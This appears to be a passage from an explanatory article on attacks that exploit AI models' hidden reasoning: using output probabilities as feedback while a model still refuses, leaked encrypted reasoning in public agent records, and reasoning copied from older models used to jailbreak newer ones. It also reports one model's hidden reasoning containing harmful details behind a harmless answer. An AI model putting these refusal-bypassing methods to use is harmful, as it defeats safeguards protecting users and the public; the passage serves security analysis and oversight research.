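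The researchers took each opening from the model's own response to one of the two versions, so that opening was bound to be more likely with that version. The result therefore does little to explain why the attack works. But an attacker could use such probabilities to see whether a change had brought an attempt closer to success while the model was still refusing. This feedback is more precise than a written reason, though it would help against a closed model only if that model reacted similarly.

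### How long hidden reasoning stays hidden

The companies appear to have blocked the 2026 attacks, but that doesn't remove what people have already learned. Panfilov and colleagues found 6,708 public records of AI agents' work that still contained encrypted reasoning, which the people who published the records couldn't read. A company can change how its service handles these copies, but it can't delete them from other people's computers.

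Panfilov and colleagues argue that encrypted reasoning can only be semi-hidden as long as a model needs to use it later in a conversation. One alternative is to delete the reasoning after each answer, which several providers already allow. The model then can't use its earlier reasoning, which could be a serious loss for an agent in the middle of a long programming task.

A breach can also expose material that a summary would have filtered out. In one test, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer, but its hidden reasoning contained harmful details. Companies that avoid training hidden reasoning to look presentable depend more on keeping it private.

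Fixing a leak stops an attacker who needs a new reasoning trace after each refusal, but not one who imitates old examples. Reasoning from o1 still helped Li and colleagues attack GPT-5.

That finding complicates another proposal by Panfilov and colleagues, who suggest that companies might eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models. Outsiders could then look for deception and unfaithful summaries without a company's permission. But attackers could also use the traces to help them imitate newer models, so a company would first have to test whether its current models resist reasoning copied from the old ones.
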